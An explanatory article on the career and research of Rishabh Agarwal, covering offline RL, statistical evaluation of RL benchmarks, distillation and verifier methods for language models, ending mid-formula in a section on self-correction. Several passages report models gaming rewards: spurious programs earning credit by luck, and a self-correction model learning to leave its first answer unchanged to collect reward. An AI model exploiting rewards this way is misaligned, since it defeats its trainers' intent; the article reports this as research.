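# Rishabh Agarwal: career and research from Google Brain to Periodic Labs

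## Early career and first research at Google Brain, 2018–2020

Rishabh Agarwal is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. He spent most of his career at Google, first in Google Brain and then at Google DeepMind. In 2025 he moved to Meta, and from there to the startup Periodic Labs. His best-known works are a 2021 paper on how to measure progress in RL, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and a method for training small language models called on-policy distillation. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Agarwal, Rishabh* lists 67 publications from 2019 to 2026, counting workshop and conference versions of the same paper separately.

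| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Joins Google Brain; spends a year in Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto |
| February 2019 and April 2020 | Signs Google blog posts as an AI Resident |
| By February 2022 | Research scientist at Google Brain in Montréal, with a doctorate at the research institute Mila in the same period |
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, Montréal; later also adjunct professor at McGill University |
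| April 2025 | Meta |
| August 2025 | Announces that he is leaving Meta |
| By October 2025 | Periodic Labs, his latest known post as of December 2026 |

The 2018 start date is based partly on Agarwal's own count. In a farewell post of August 25, 2025, which the Indian news site Storyboard18 quotes in *Who is Rishabh Agarwal, the IIT Bombay grad who exited Meta* (2025), he wrote of "7.5 years across Google Brain, DeepMind, and Meta". Taken literally, that puts his start in early 2018.

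### Bombay and Toronto

Agarwal earned his degree in computer science and engineering at IIT Bombay, according to his Mila biography. As a student he worked on evaluation functions for Scrabble, which estimate how good a position is without playing the game to its end. Much of his later work addresses a closely related problem. Storyboard18 also reports that he interned at the music service Saavn, where he worked on search, and at Tower Research Capital, where he worked on algorithmic trading.

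Agarwal says he then spent a year in the Toronto team of Hinton, the neural network pioneer. He joined Google as a trainee; Storyboard18 wrongly reports that he joined as a senior research scientist. A footnote to his first Google paper, *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (2019) by Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, credits the work to the "Google AI Residency Program", a fixed-term scheme for people starting out in machine learning research. A blog post of the same title, published that February by Agarwal and Norouzi (2019), lists him as a "Google AI Resident". He held the senior title in a later job, and it appears in Google Research's *Rishabh Agarwal*, a profile from his time at DeepMind in Montréal.

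Agarwal's residency was formal, but it doesn't correspond neatly to a single year in Toronto. He was still signing as an AI Resident on April 14, 2020, more than two years after the start date that his own count implies, and he may well have spent part of the residency in Montréal. His biographies list Montréal after Toronto but don't date the move. TWIML AI's podcast page *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2022) places him in Montréal in February 2022. He probably moved well before then, since his two doctoral supervisors at Mila were already co-authors on his 2021 papers.

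### Reinforcement learning, with Breakout as the example

In the Atari 2600 game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A program learning the game, called the agent, receives the screen image as its state, chooses an action such as moving the paddle left, and gets a reward when the ball breaks a brick. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The policy starts out close to random, and the agent learns by changing it to increase the total reward.

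The trouble is that reward comes late. A good paddle move pays off only when the ball reaches the bricks, perhaps a second later, and nothing in the score marks which move earned the points. The algorithm DQN (deep Q-network) handles this with a neural network that estimates a Q-value, written Q(s, a), for every action a in state s: the total future reward the agent can get if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, which yields a reward r and a new state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

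r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. One guess gets corrected by a slightly later guess plus a bit of real reward.

That update does not depend on who chose the action. An on-policy algorithm learns only from games played with its current policy, so it needs new games each time the policy changes. DQN is off-policy, so it can also learn from games played by an earlier version of itself or by another player. DQN still plays while it learns, but in offline RL the agent stops playing and learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Offline RL is attractive for robots and self-driving cars, where new trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous but old logs are plentiful.

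### Learning from recorded games

In 2019 most researchers expected offline training to work poorly because the agent can't test its estimates. Suppose that in some Breakout position the recorded player never moved left. The network still produces a Q-value for moving left, and with no data behind it that value may be far too high. If so, the maximum in the training target selects it, and the error spreads to earlier states. An online agent would soon try the move, lose the ball and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it. Earlier studies had reported that standard off-policy algorithms diverged or performed poorly on fixed data, and the usual remedy was to keep the new policy close to the actions in the recordings.

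Agarwal took up the question with Mohammad Norouzi and Dale Schuurmans, also of Google Brain. They presented a first version, "Striving for Simplicity in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning", at a NeurIPS workshop in 2019, and the final paper appeared at ICML in 2020. According to *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal and Norouzi, 2020), the group first trained DQN on 60 Atari games, five separate times per game, for 200 million frames each time, and saved every step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. To make the games less predictable, the console repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of using its new choice. This produced 300 datasets totalling 60 billion frames. The group released all of them as the DQN Replay Dataset, in which the data for each game is about 3.5 times the size of ImageNet, the standard collection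 of labelled photographs.

They then trained new agents on the recordings alone and compared them with the online DQN at the end of its training, when it played best. The plain DQN algorithm, trained offline, did worse than that benchmark on all but a few games. QR-DQN, a variant that predicts the whole spread of possible future rewards where DQN predicts one expected value, beat the benchmark on most games. Both had the same data and neither touched a game during training, so the choice of algorithm decided a good part of the outcome. (The benchmark is a fairly soft one. QR-DQN is a stronger algorithm than DQN online too, and beating an online DQN doesn't mean that the offline version lost nothing by being offline.)

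The paper's own algorithm, Random Ensemble Mixture (REM), is a small change to DQN. The network produces several Q-value estimates, Q₁ to Q_K, for each action. At every training step REM draws random weights α₁ to α_K, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and forms the mixture

Q_α(s, a) = α₁Q₁(s, a) + … + α_K Q_K(s, a).

It then applies the ordinary DQN update to the mixture, with the same weights on both sides of the equation. A weighted average of several estimates of a Q-value is itself an estimate of that Q-value, so every mixture should satisfy the equation, and training on random mixtures pushes the network towards that result. The group borrowed the idea from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it generalises better. They also tried a simpler design, Ensemble-DQN, which trains several estimates and averages them only when the agent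 plays.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained the offline agents for five times as many iterations as the online DQN. They reported median scores over the 60 games, on a scale where a random player gets 0% and the fully trained online DQN gets 100%. Offline REM scored higher than offline QR-DQN and offline DQN. Its lead over online DQN was also larger than that of C51, a strong agent that learns by playing. When REM learned by playing, with four Q-networks, it did about as well as QR-DQN, so its benefits weren't limited to learning from recorded data.

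Agarwal and Norouzi describe two tests of how much these results depended on the data, each using a tenth of the recording. The first used a random tenth of the steps from the whole of DQN's training, and REM and QR-DQN roughly matched the fully trained DQN. The second used the first 20 million frames of each game, when DQN was still a weak player. REM and QR-DQN beat the best policy in that data, but that policy was far below the fully trained one. An offline agent can therefore do better than the player it learns from by combining pieces of many different games, provided the recording contains those pieces.

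The DQN recordings follow a player from random button-pressing to competence, so they include most of the mistakes and their consequences. By contrast, a log from careful human drivers would contain very few crashes, and an agent trained on it would learn little about how bad a crash is. The group therefore claims only that good algorithms work offline if the data is large and diverse enough. They attribute the earlier failures to data size, diversity and choice of algorithm. In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint, they found that the standard algorithm TD3 did about as well as a purpose-built offline method when trained on large, diverse data.

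The two authors also acknowledge a limitation in their evaluation. They measured the offline agents by letting them play the real games, and reported the best average score. Someone with only a log would have to choose settings and decide when to stop training without playing. The paper shows that agents can learn good policies from fixed data, but identifying those policies without playing the games was still an open problem. Agarwal continued working on offline RL as a co-author of the 2020 benchmark suite *RL Unplugged*. The same year he co-authored a study of how DQN-style agents reuse stored experience, whose first author, William Fedus, later co-founded Periodic Labs.

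### Rewards that can't tell luck from skill

Agarwal's first Google paper, written during his residency, deals with rewards that, unlike those in Atari games, don't reliably reflect whether an agent has done what was intended. In the main task, an agent must turn a question about a table into a small program that finds the answer, and the only feedback is whether the answer was right. For example, the question might be which nation won the most silver medals. If the United States leads in both gold and silver, a program that looks up the most gold medals also returns the right nation and earns full reward. An agent that learns to use this program will fail on tables where different nations lead in gold and silver.

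Agarwal and colleagues addressed this in two stages. They first collected as many different successful programs as they could, including those that reached the right answer by luck. Then they learned a second reward to rank the programs, using features such as a program's length and how well it matched the names in the question. Their method, Meta Reward Learning, sets the weights of those features in a loop. It updates the policy on the training questions using the current weights, checks it on held-out questions, and shifts the weights in the direction that would have improved its performance there. No human has to label the correct programs. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.1% on the benchmark WikiTableQuestions and from 72.4% to 74.8% on WikiSQL, both the best results at the time for training on answers alone. On WikiSQL, 1.8 of the 2.4 points came from the wider search and 0.6 from the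 learned reward.

In a maze experiment, the learned reward closed about a fifth of the performance gap between an agent trained with the plain reward and one that had seen only correct routes. The agents had to follow written directions to a goal, and the researchers deliberately mixed in routes that reached the goal while ignoring the directions. Every agent scored about 100% on the training mazes. On new mazes, the agent with the plain reward scored 69.8%, the one with the learned reward scored 74.5%, and the one that had seen only correct routes scored 92.6%.

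### Neural Additive Models

The third project has no reinforcement learning in it. Agarwal worked on it with Hinton and with Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, who had spent years on models that doctors can read. An ordinary neural network mixes all its inputs together, so nobody can easily say why it gave a patient a high risk score. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each input its own small network and simply added up the outputs:

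prediction = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K),

where β is a constant and, for yes-or-no questions, a final function turns the sum into a probability. The networks train together, but each sees one input, such as age. Plot each one as a curve and you have the entire model on a page or so, exactly as it computes.

The additive model can't represent interactions between inputs. This hardly mattered for predicting deaths in intensive care. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.830, compared with 0.832 for an unrestricted neural network and 0.791 for logistic regression, the traditional interpretable model. For Californian house prices, its error was about 14% larger than the unrestricted network's, perhaps because location depends on latitude and longitude together. Boosted-tree models of the same additive form were already about as accurate, so the argument for using neural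 networks was their flexibility, for instance in training one model on several related tasks at once.

The team also tried the model on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had released the records in 2016 after investigating COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to predict reoffending. The model's curve for race gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk than white or Asian defendants. Because the model sums its curves, a user can set that one to zero after training without changing the others, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues advise against deleting race from the data before training, since the model would then tend to learn the same bias through other inputs that correlate with race, making the bias much harder to see.

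## Doctoral research at Mila and the NeurIPS award, 2020–2023

Agarwal returned to Atari games for his doctorate, which he did at Mila and the Université de Montréal while working at Google. His supervisors were Aaron Courville, of the university, and Marc Bellemare, who was also a colleague at Google. Bellemare ran Google Brain's RL team in Montréal from 2017 to 2023, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Marc Bellemare*. His own doctoral research had introduced the Atari 2600 as a benchmark for RL, according to his home page, *Marc G. Bellemare*. Bellemare's page *Students* lists Agarwal's areas as offline RL and RL evaluation. Agarwal probably began the doctorate in or around 2020, because he was still an AI Resident that April and what seems to be his first paper with Bellemare reached a NeurIPS workshop later that year. He still gave Mila as an affiliation on his 2022 paper about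 reusing trained agents, and he had finished by the time he wrote his Mila biography at Google DeepMind.

That first paper is about agents that learn a few versions of a game and then fail on a slightly different one. Two screens can look very different but require the same moves. Agarwal, Bellemare and two co-authors defined a measure that counts two states as similar when the best actions in them, and in the states that follow, are similar. They trained the network to represent such states alike, which improved its performance on new versions.

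One of those co-authors, Pablo Samuel Castro of Google Brain, worked with Agarwal on all the main papers of these years, as did Max Schwarzer, a doctoral student under the same two supervisors. According to his *About Me* page, Schwarzer finished his doctorate in March 2024, led post-training at OpenAI and joined Anthropic in March 2026.

Agarwal pursued a separate line of research mainly with Aviral Kumar, who worked on offline RL with Sergey Levine. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues found that a Q-network loses expressive power the longer it learns from its own earlier estimates. In a follow-up called DR3, which Mila lists among Agarwal's publications, they traced part of the problem to the network's internal representations, in which an action and the one that follows it become nearly identical. DR3 adds a term to the training objective to counteract this, and it made existing offline methods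 more stable.

### How chance distorts rankings

Two training runs of the same RL algorithm on the same game may end with very different scores. The network starts from random numbers, the agent explores partly at random, and the game itself may include randomness. Fixing the random seeds doesn't eliminate the variation, because calculations on graphics processors (GPUs) aren't fully repeatable. Yet most papers reported only 3 to 10 runs per task, because more would have taken too much computing time. Five runs on each of the 50-odd games in the standard Atari benchmark took over 1,000 days of GPU time. Researchers summarized each algorithm's runs as a single number and ranked the algorithms by it.

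In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured how much of such a ranking could be luck. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games on which an agent gets only 100,000 steps of practice per game, or two to three hours of play. They trained five well-known algorithms, DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR, 100 times each on every game. All five are variations on a descendant of DQN, and SPR was Schwarzer's own. With a variant of DrQ and extra runs of DER, this came to 18,200 training runs and roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

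The group used its 100 runs to simulate what an ordinary lab does. They drew, for example, 5 of the runs at random, computed the score that a paper would have reported, and repeated this 100,000 times. The scores varied widely, so other labs could have published quite different results for the same algorithm with equal justification. Several of the published figures were well away from the centre of the simulated distribution.

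The median, the usual summary on this benchmark, is part of the problem. Researchers first rescale each score so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They then average the runs for each game and take the median of the 26 averages. The result depends only on the scores of the two middle games and on which side of the middle the other 24 fall. This wastes most of the data and lets a little luck in the middle games change the result.

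The median from a few runs is biased (wrong on average) as well as noisy. SPR's expected median with 5 runs differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over the DrQ variant. The size and direction of the bias vary between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison.

To find out how many runs a sound comparison would take, the group compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. When they compared SPR with an unmodified copy, differences of 20% were still possible at 100 runs. The confidence intervals for the median suggested that comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers informally considered enough and more than most projects could manage.

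Agarwal's group found that some published rankings were unreliable. The reported medians put OTR ahead of DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be the better algorithm. CURL's claimed lead over DER came from how CURL was evaluated. Its developers had tested the agent ten times during training and reported the best result, whereas the usual practice is to report performance at the end. The best of ten noisy measurements is nearly always too high. When Agarwal's group evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above the published figure for CURL, and under equal conditions the evidence strongly favoured DER. A similar procedure explained much of the reported gain of another algorithm, SUNRISE, whose developers had picked the best of eight settings separately for each game.

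A small number of runs can also hide a real difference. SPR's improvement over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that it was real.

### The remedies

Because 100 runs was impractical, the group looked for methods that get more information from a handful. They proposed replacing the mean and the median with the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all runs on all tasks, drops the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest.

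Suppose an agent runs twice on each of four tasks and scores (0, 0.5), (0.1, 0.2), (0.4, 1.0) and (0.9, 9.0). The mean of the eight scores is 1.51, which is higher than seven of them. The IQM leaves out the two lowest scores, 0 and 0.1, and the two highest, 1.0 and 9.0, and averages the other four to get 0.50. If the 9.0 had been 0.9, the mean would fall by two thirds and the IQM would stay the same. The median of the task averages wouldn't change either, but it is too insensitive, because it would also stay the same if the agent scored 0 in both runs of the second task.

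| Scores | Mean | Median of task averages | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 9.0 replaced by 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Second task at 0 in both runs | 1.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Outlier scores on the game James Bond raised the averages of two well-known agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, over the whole benchmark. Both agents scored more than 50 on a scale where a human gets 1.

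An IQM from a few runs is still an estimate, so the group wanted papers to report a range with it. They compute the range with a stratified bootstrap. For each task, they draw as many scores as there were runs from that task's own scores, allowing the same score to come up more than once. One draw from the example is (0.5, 0.5), (0.1, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4) and (9.0, 9.0), which has an IQM of 0.45 and a mean of 2.51. They repeat this 50,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting IQMs form the interval. Drawing within each task keeps the mix of easy and hard tasks constant. Pooling the tasks also helps with the shortage of data. Two runs on one task provide very little information, but 5 runs on each of the 26 tasks in Atari 100k give 130 scores.

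A performance profile shows the scores that a single number hides. For M tasks with N runs each, where x(m, n) is the score of run n on task m, the profile gives for every threshold τ

F(τ) = (number of scores x(m, n) above τ) / (M · N).

In the example, half of the runs score above 0.45 and a quarter score above 0.95. Plotting the fraction of runs above each score as a curve for each algorithm shows whether one algorithm is better throughout or only on the games where it already does well. The curves often cross, and then any single ranking depends on which part of the score range the reader cares about.

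The group also proposed two supplementary measures. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, usually human level; scores above the target don't offset shortfalls. The probability of improvement is the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task, by any margin. Agarwal and his co-authors released the individual runs behind their results, along with code for all of these in a free Python library, rliable.

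They then applied the tools to data from other benchmarks, much of which the original researchers had supplied. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to have beaten. On Procgen, which tests whether agents can handle new game levels, the algorithm UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of outperforming PLR, the method it was supposed to improve on. For several other claimed improvements on Procgen, the probability was 50–70%. Most of those algorithms may well be improvements, but some of the probabilities were close to the 50% expected if neither algorithm were better.

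### Limits of the method, and Agarwal's views on evaluation

The confidence intervals need more training runs than many papers include. The group checked them by training DER 200 times and counting how often an interval from a small subset of runs contained the value from all 200. With about 10 runs per game, the share was close to the intended 95%. With 3 runs, a common number at the time, the intervals were too narrow, so a lab following the group's advice would still be overconfident in its results.

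The intervals cover only the uncertainty about what would happen if someone repeated the experiment on the same games. They became much wider when the group also resampled the games to estimate how an algorithm might perform on a different selection. The method also evaluates algorithms after their developers have tuned the settings. In 2020, Jordan and colleagues had proposed testing algorithms without any tuning, which addresses a harder question but takes 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task.

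On the full Atari benchmark, the ranking of algorithms also depended on whether the group used median, IQM or optimality gap. Newer algorithms tended to look better on the first two and worse on the third, apparently because they had improved on games where agents already did well and got worse on difficult ones. The IQM misses some of this decline because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores. Agarwal and his co-authors call the best aggregate measure an open question, and suggest that researchers who mainly care about hard tasks report the average of that bottom quarter.

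Agarwal and his co-authors advise against significance tests because these give a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree. They ask researchers to publish the results of every individual run so that others can redo the statistics. They don't expect faster computers to solve the problem, since forty-year-old video games were enough to cause it and benchmarks grow along with the hardware. They recognise that researchers might resist careful statistics, which usually lead to more modest claims, so they want conferences and reviewers to demand more rigour. Agarwal discussed these incentives, and how other researchers had received the paper, on the TWIML AI podcast in February 2022.

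### The NeurIPS award

By then the paper had won one of the six Outstanding Paper Awards at NeurIPS 2021. According to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients*, the committee started with 62 candidates (the papers with a talk slot and those that senior reviewers had nominated) and cut these to 32, then 13, then 6. The conference had received 9,122 submissions, according to McGill University's *Precup and Bellemare win NeurIPS outstanding paper awards!* (2021).

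Explaining this choice, Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the usual way of reporting results makes it hard to tell whether a new algorithm is a consistent and sizeable advance. They also point out that the proposed measures work with few runs, which may be all a lab with little computing power can manage.

### Reusing trained agents

The amount of computation needed for training, which had kept the number of runs so low, was also the subject of Agarwal's next large project. RL researchers normally train every new agent from scratch, but this is impractical for large projects. OpenAI trained its system for the video game Dota 2 for ten months while its developers kept changing the code and the game, and they improvised ways to transfer the old network to each new version. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) proposed making such reuse standard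 practice and developing general methods for it.

In their test case, a student agent learns from a teacher, a DQN agent that has trained for 400 million frames, or about a week on one GPU. The student gets 10 million frames and a small sample of the teacher's recorded play. Copying the teacher's network works only if the student has the same design, and they wanted researchers to be able to change the design. Imitation alone isn't enough either, because it teaches the student which action to take, but the student must also learn what each action is worth to keep improving.

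The group's method, QDagger, trains the student on both at once. The student first learns from the recordings. It then plays for itself, updating its Q-values from the rewards and also moving its action probabilities towards those the teacher would have chosen in the same positions. The weight on the teacher's advice shrinks as training goes on and reaches zero after 6 million frames, so the student ends up independent. (Agarwal later used a similar arrangement for language models, in which the student produces the material and the teacher grades it step by step.)

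QDagger was the only one of six methods whose student outperformed the teacher within the 10 million frames, and it did so in 75% of runs. A student trained from scratch reached an IQM of about 0.39, on a scale where the teacher scores 1. Agarwal and colleagues reported these results with the tools of the 2021 paper but used only three runs on each of ten games, and that paper had found the intervals too narrow with three runs. The reduction in training also depends on already having a teacher, since the 10 million frames exclude the 400 million used to train it. The group also reported gains on a simulated walking robot and on simulated navigation of stratospheric balloons. Agarwal helped organise a workshop on the subject at ICLR 2023 in Kigali.

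### Bigger networks on Atari 100k

Schwarzer was the first author of *Bigger, Better, Faster* (ICML 2023), and Castro and Agarwal were the last two. The group returned to Atari 100k, the benchmark from the 2021 case study, and tested how well an agent could play after two to three hours of practice per game with a larger network and more computation. With suitable changes to the training, the agent exceeded human-level performance on the benchmark as a whole, using about a quarter of the computation of the best earlier system. An agent can exceed human level overall and still play some of the 26 games worse than a person does.

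## Language models at Google DeepMind, 2023–2025: distillation, verifiers and debate

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London laboratory, and Agarwal became a research scientist in the Montréal office of the new Google DeepMind. He had probably begun to work on language models by then, since the first version of his best-known paper on them appeared that June. His background in RL was useful for this work because text generation can be described in RL terms. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Those probabilities are the policy, and the text so far is the state. Agarwal had used Atari games to study how much an agent can learn from someone else's play and how much it has to learn from its own, and he now studied the same question with text.

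He also became an adjunct professor in the School of Computer Science at McGill University. Mila listed McGill among his affiliations by October 2024, though he may have started earlier.

### On-policy distillation

Large language models are expensive to run, so developers often use distillation, training a small model (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of a large one (the teacher). Hinton and two colleagues popularised the method in 2015. The standard version uses a fixed set of texts, written by people or by the teacher. The teacher computes its probabilities for the next token at every position, and the student learns to match them.

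Problems arise when the student generates its own text. Suppose it is solving a word problem about 3 boxes of 12 pencils and writes that there are 38 pencils instead of 36. Its training texts were mostly correct solutions, so it has seen few examples of how to continue from a wrong number. It is now more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it even further from its training data. One group had argued in 2019 that this mismatch between training texts and the model's own output may not be critical, while several others had linked it to poor text.

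Robotics researchers had met the same problem and had a remedy: let the learner act, ask an expert what it would have done in each situation the learner got into, and train on the expert's answers. Agarwal's QDagger had already applied a version of this to Atari. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied it to text with a method they called Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD). Each training step goes as follows:

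1. With probability λ, the student writes answers to a batch of prompts. Otherwise the batch comes from the fixed dataset.
2. Both models process each answer and give their probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The algorithm measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are at each position, and averages this over the answer.
4. It adjusts the student to make that average smaller.

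For a prompt x and an answer y of N tokens, the average distance is

d(x, y) = (1/N) · Σₙ D(teacher's probabilities after y₁ … yₙ₋₁ ‖ student's probabilities after y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

where D is a divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The loss that training reduces is

L = (1 − λ) · (average of d over the dataset) + λ · (average of d over the student's own answers).

Setting λ to 0 gives standard distillation, while setting it to 1 gives on-policy distillation, in which the student learns only from text it has generated. In the pencil example, the teacher would give "38" a very low probability, so training would make the student less likely to write it. A reward for correct final answers would indicate that there was an error but not where it occurred.

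GKD simplifies step 4 by treating the student's answer as fixed, ignoring the fact that a changed student would have written a different answer. Agarwal and his co-authors argue that this keeps training simple and stable. MiniLLM, which another group developed at the same time, does account for the effect but needs several extra techniques to control the resulting noise. GKD needs a student that already writes passable answers, so Agarwal and his co-authors first fine-tuned each student in the ordinary way.

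### Two ways to measure the distance

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c)),

with the sum running over all tokens c. It isn't symmetric. Forward KL puts the teacher in the place of P and the student in the place of Q, and reverse KL swaps them. The difference matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly and has to be wrong in one way or another. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and two possible students:

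| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Student B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Forward KL is lower for student B. It weights each token by the teacher's probability, so A incurs a heavy penalty for giving too little probability to token 2, which is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability and is lower for student A, because B puts a third of its probability on token 3, which has almost none under the teacher.

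If the students pick tokens at random according to these probabilities, B writes the bad token a third of the time and A only 2% of the time, but A's text is less varied. If they always write their most likely token, both choose token 1 and the difference disappears. The group saw much the same pattern in its tests on summaries. With random sampling, measures close to reverse KL gave better but less varied summaries. When the students always wrote their most likely token, the choice of measure hardly mattered. The best measure also depended on the task. A blend close to forward KL worked well for translation, and reverse KL was clearly better for training a student to follow instructions of many kinds.

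### The T5 experiments

The teacher was a version of T5, Google's open language model, with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. The group compared on-policy distillation with the standard methods on summarising news articles, translating English into German and solving grade-school maths problems. On average across the three student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as the standard methods did on summaries, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on maths.

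These figures compare improvements, which can be small in absolute terms. The smallest student model started at 25.6 on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation resembles a human one, and the teacher was at 28, a gap of less than 2.5 points. The teacher model for maths solved only 27.9% of the test problems.

On-policy distillation also needed much less data. With 5% of the news articles and no human-written summaries, it gave better results for the smallest student than standard distillation did with all the articles and their summaries. When teacher and student were the same size, the student ended up better than its teacher on the maths problems. Having the student write its own training text roughly doubled the computation needed to train on those problems, but Agarwal and his co-authors argue that a widely used model costs far more to run than to fine-tune.

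Since the student is already producing its own text, the developers can add a reward and do RL at the same time. The combined objective is

(1 − α) · reward − α · (distance from the teacher),

where α sets the balance. The group tried this on summaries, with a reward from a separate model that judged whether the article supported the summary. The student's summaries became more faithful to the articles than those of its teacher, which was 12 times larger, and they were also closer to human-written summaries than before.

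ImitKD, a 2020 forerunner of on-policy distillation, trained the student on a mixture of its own text and a fixed dataset. Agarwal's group used the student's text alone, which usually worked better than the mixture on maths, and let the choice of divergence vary. According to Agarwal, Google used the method to post-train Gemma 2, its 2024 family of small open models. The technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), cites both his paper and MiniLLM. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), other companies later adopted newer forms of distillation, including Alibaba for Qwen3.

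### Learning without a teacher

Distillation requires a better model to learn from, which the developers of the largest models may not have. In maths and programming, though, a computer can check answers. Agarwal worked on three methods that use these checks to train a model on its own answers.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used a simple training method they called ReST-EM. Agarwal was one of three joint leads and handled the writing, the evaluations and the distillation experiments. Google's PaLM 2 model generated 32 solutions to each training problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The group kept solutions with the right final answer, up to ten per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The improved model then generated the solutions for the next round. The largest PaLM 2 model's accuracy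 on new problems rose by 6.34 percentage points.

The model's own solutions also made better training material than human ones, even when the group used one of each for the same 5,000 or so problems. The group suspects that this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway, which fits the argument for on-policy distillation. (Agarwal later found that model-written solutions also work well as examples in a prompt, in a study of many-shot in-context learning, which supplies hundreds or thousands of examples without retraining the model.)

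Checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning, a problem Agarwal had addressed in 2019. Such solutions became much more common when the group showed the model the correct answer in advance, and they dropped the idea. Overfitting was another problem. On a smaller set of programming problems, a second round made the model worse on new ones. Accuracy on MATH also dipped slightly when the group went from 2,000 training questions to 4,000. They thought this might be chance, but repeating the experiment would have cost too much, which made the shortage of runs worse than the one Agarwal had documented in Atari research.

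### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

ReST-EM discards incorrect solutions, but they are useful for training a verifier, a model that judges whether a proposed answer is correct. With a good verifier, a developer can have a model write many solutions to a problem and pick the one the verifier scores highest. Most verifiers at the time produced a score without writing out any reasoning.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier to write a step-by-step check of a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" on whether the solution was correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks. Lunjun Zhang, a University of Toronto student, led the project during an internship with Agarwal, who had conceived it with Aviral Kumar, his collaborator on offline RL.

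In one test problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution missed the word "each" and used $10 as the price of the pair. An ordinary verifier scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the generative verifier found the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

The group had Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks with a correct solution for reference, and kept those that reached the right verdict. They then trained a much smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, on these checks. When Gemma picked among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to grade-school problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

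Part of that gain comes from having many solutions to choose from, and an ordinary verifier would have captured some of it. On a set of college maths questions, single answers were right 47.6% of the time. An ordinary verifier raised this to 53.0%, and the generative verifier raised it to 56.1%. The generative verifier had trained only on grade-school maths, so it is impressive that it helped at all. It is also slower. On MATH it matched an ordinary verifier with 6.4 times fewer solutions to choose from, but that comparison leaves out the computation needed to write 32 checks for each solution.

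### Teaching a model to correct itself

Asking a language model to check its own work often made its answers worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt. When told that there might be an error and asked to try again, its accuracy fell to 41.4%, because it spoiled many more right answers than it fixed wrong ones.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried fine-tuning a model on recorded examples of successful corrections. The model learned to fix the recorded mistakes but got worse at fixing its own, which had changed during training. Ordinary RL avoided that mismatch, but the model learned to give its best answer on the first attempt and then leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward on the training problems as making a correction.

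Their method, SCoRe, makes correction pay. In the first stage, RL improves the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, mistakes included. In the second stage, RL trains both attempts, and the reward for the second one is

r₂ + 10 · (r₂ − r₁),

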